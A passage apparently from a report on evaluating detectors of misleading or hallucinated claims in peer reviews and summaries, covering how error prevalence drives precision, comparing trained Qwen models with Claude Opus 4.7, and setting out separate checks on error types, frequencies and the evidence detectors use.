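| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 14 | 388 | 3% |
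| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Training on inserted errors helped both Qwen models find more real errors and raise fewer false alarms. But Claude Opus 4.7, without that training, was far more precise. It missed three errors, which is too few to show that it is worse at finding them. The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 83%.

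A separate check suggests that few of the 252 false alarms could be real errors that the experts overlooked. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews, manually inspected 200 of the flagged cases, and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim in the paper.

### Why a balanced test set hides false alarms

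Precision depends on how common the errors are. If a share π of all items are misleading, and a detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this formula to two of the detectors from HalluPeer. The second row is the rate in the real reviews. The last row is roughly the rate at which Worledge and colleagues found word-for-word quotations taken out of context.

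| Share of items with errors | Qwen3-32B, trained (r = 100%, f = 22.1%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (r = 85%, f = 0.26%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 1.7% | 7% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 39% |

In a test set where half the items are misleading, the trained Qwen model would have a precision of 82%, but at the real rate of errors, thirteen in every fourteen of its flags are wrong. The 39% figure for Claude is very approximate because it is based on only three false alarms.

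Software that looks for faulty citations has the same problem when faulty citations are rare. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of references were faulty, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. The share would be even lower for two DeepSeek models, although they catch at least 89% of the faulty references. Reporting AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because measures of that kind don't depend on how common the errors are (*Prevalence Determines Precision*, 2026).

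*HALLMARK* also points out that a benchmark's ranking of tools can survive a change in the error rate. This is true if the ranking is by precision, since the formula can be rewritten as

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · (r / f).

Changing π multiplies every detector's result by the same factor, so the detectors stay in the same order. Rankings by accuracy are less reliable. A hypothetical cautious detector that finds 70% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound items would have an accuracy of 84.5% on a balanced test set, below the trained Qwen model's 89%. But if only 1.7% of items contained errors, its precision would be 55%, compared with 7% for the Qwen model.

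Low precision may be acceptable if someone checks every flag. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first filter, which would reduce 1,161 reviews to 272 without missing any known errors. The detector would be a bad choice for blocking excerpts automatically or for showing warnings to readers, who would soon learn to ignore them.

### Checking error types, frequencies and evidence separately

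A single score can't show whether a test set's errors are of the right types, whether they occur at realistic rates, or whether the detector would use the same evidence on real text, so each of these needs a separate check.

For error types, people can collect a sample of real errors and classify them by cause, as Kwon did. Qiu and colleagues based their inserted errors on patterns seen in real hallucinations, which also helps. If w_k is the share of real errors that are of type k, and r_k is the detector's recall on that type, its expected recall on real errors is

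Σ_k w_k · r_k.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of lost qualifiers but no other errors. By Kwon's figures, it would catch about 50% of the bad records from hearsay conversations but only 6% of those from business email. This assumes the detector does equally well on manufactured and real errors of the same type. That is doubtful for hedges, since Belem and colleagues found that models often replace a hedge with stronger wording instead of deleting it. VeriCite's hand-written distortions may be closer to real errors in this respect, because annotators could reword as well as delete.

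Shortening a text can also mislead without making it sound more certain. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* tested a language model on 74 Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained harmful misinformation. The model accepted one of the 64 as sound when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries. The summaries had proportionally fewer tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty, so a simple gain in certainty doesn't explain the errors. They had also lost much of the emotional and conversational language that might have made the originals look suspicious. A test set made by deleting qualifiers would not include this kind of loss.

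To estimate frequencies, developers need a random sample of the text the detector will process, including the sound excerpts. The sound excerpts matter most for precision. In HalluPeer, the false-positive rate was about 13% on the unedited reviews in the manufactured test and 22.1% on real reviews. Correcting only for the rarity of errors would therefore have predicted a precision of 10% instead of 7%.

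Finding out what evidence a detector uses is harder. In HalluPeer, a language model had rewritten only the sentences with inserted errors, so the model's style could reveal the label. Lin and colleagues tested for this by using Mistral and Llama models instead of Qwen to insert the errors. The detector's F1 barely changed, and they conclude that the detector does not rely on superficial traces. But Proebsting and Poliak found that different models can leave similar traces, so the detector might still rely on them.

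The real reviews are better evidence because nobody had inserted errors into them. A detector that relied only on traces of editing would have been very unlikely to find all 20 errors. The detector tested here could still have relied on the reviews' wording without checking the papers. One confirmed error was in a sentence that called a method "groundbreaking", and another was in a claim about "all evaluated benchmarks". The detector might flag sweeping language like this regardless of the paper's content. Rerunning it with each review paired with the wrong paper would help settle the question, because if it flagged the same reviews, it would be responding to their tone.
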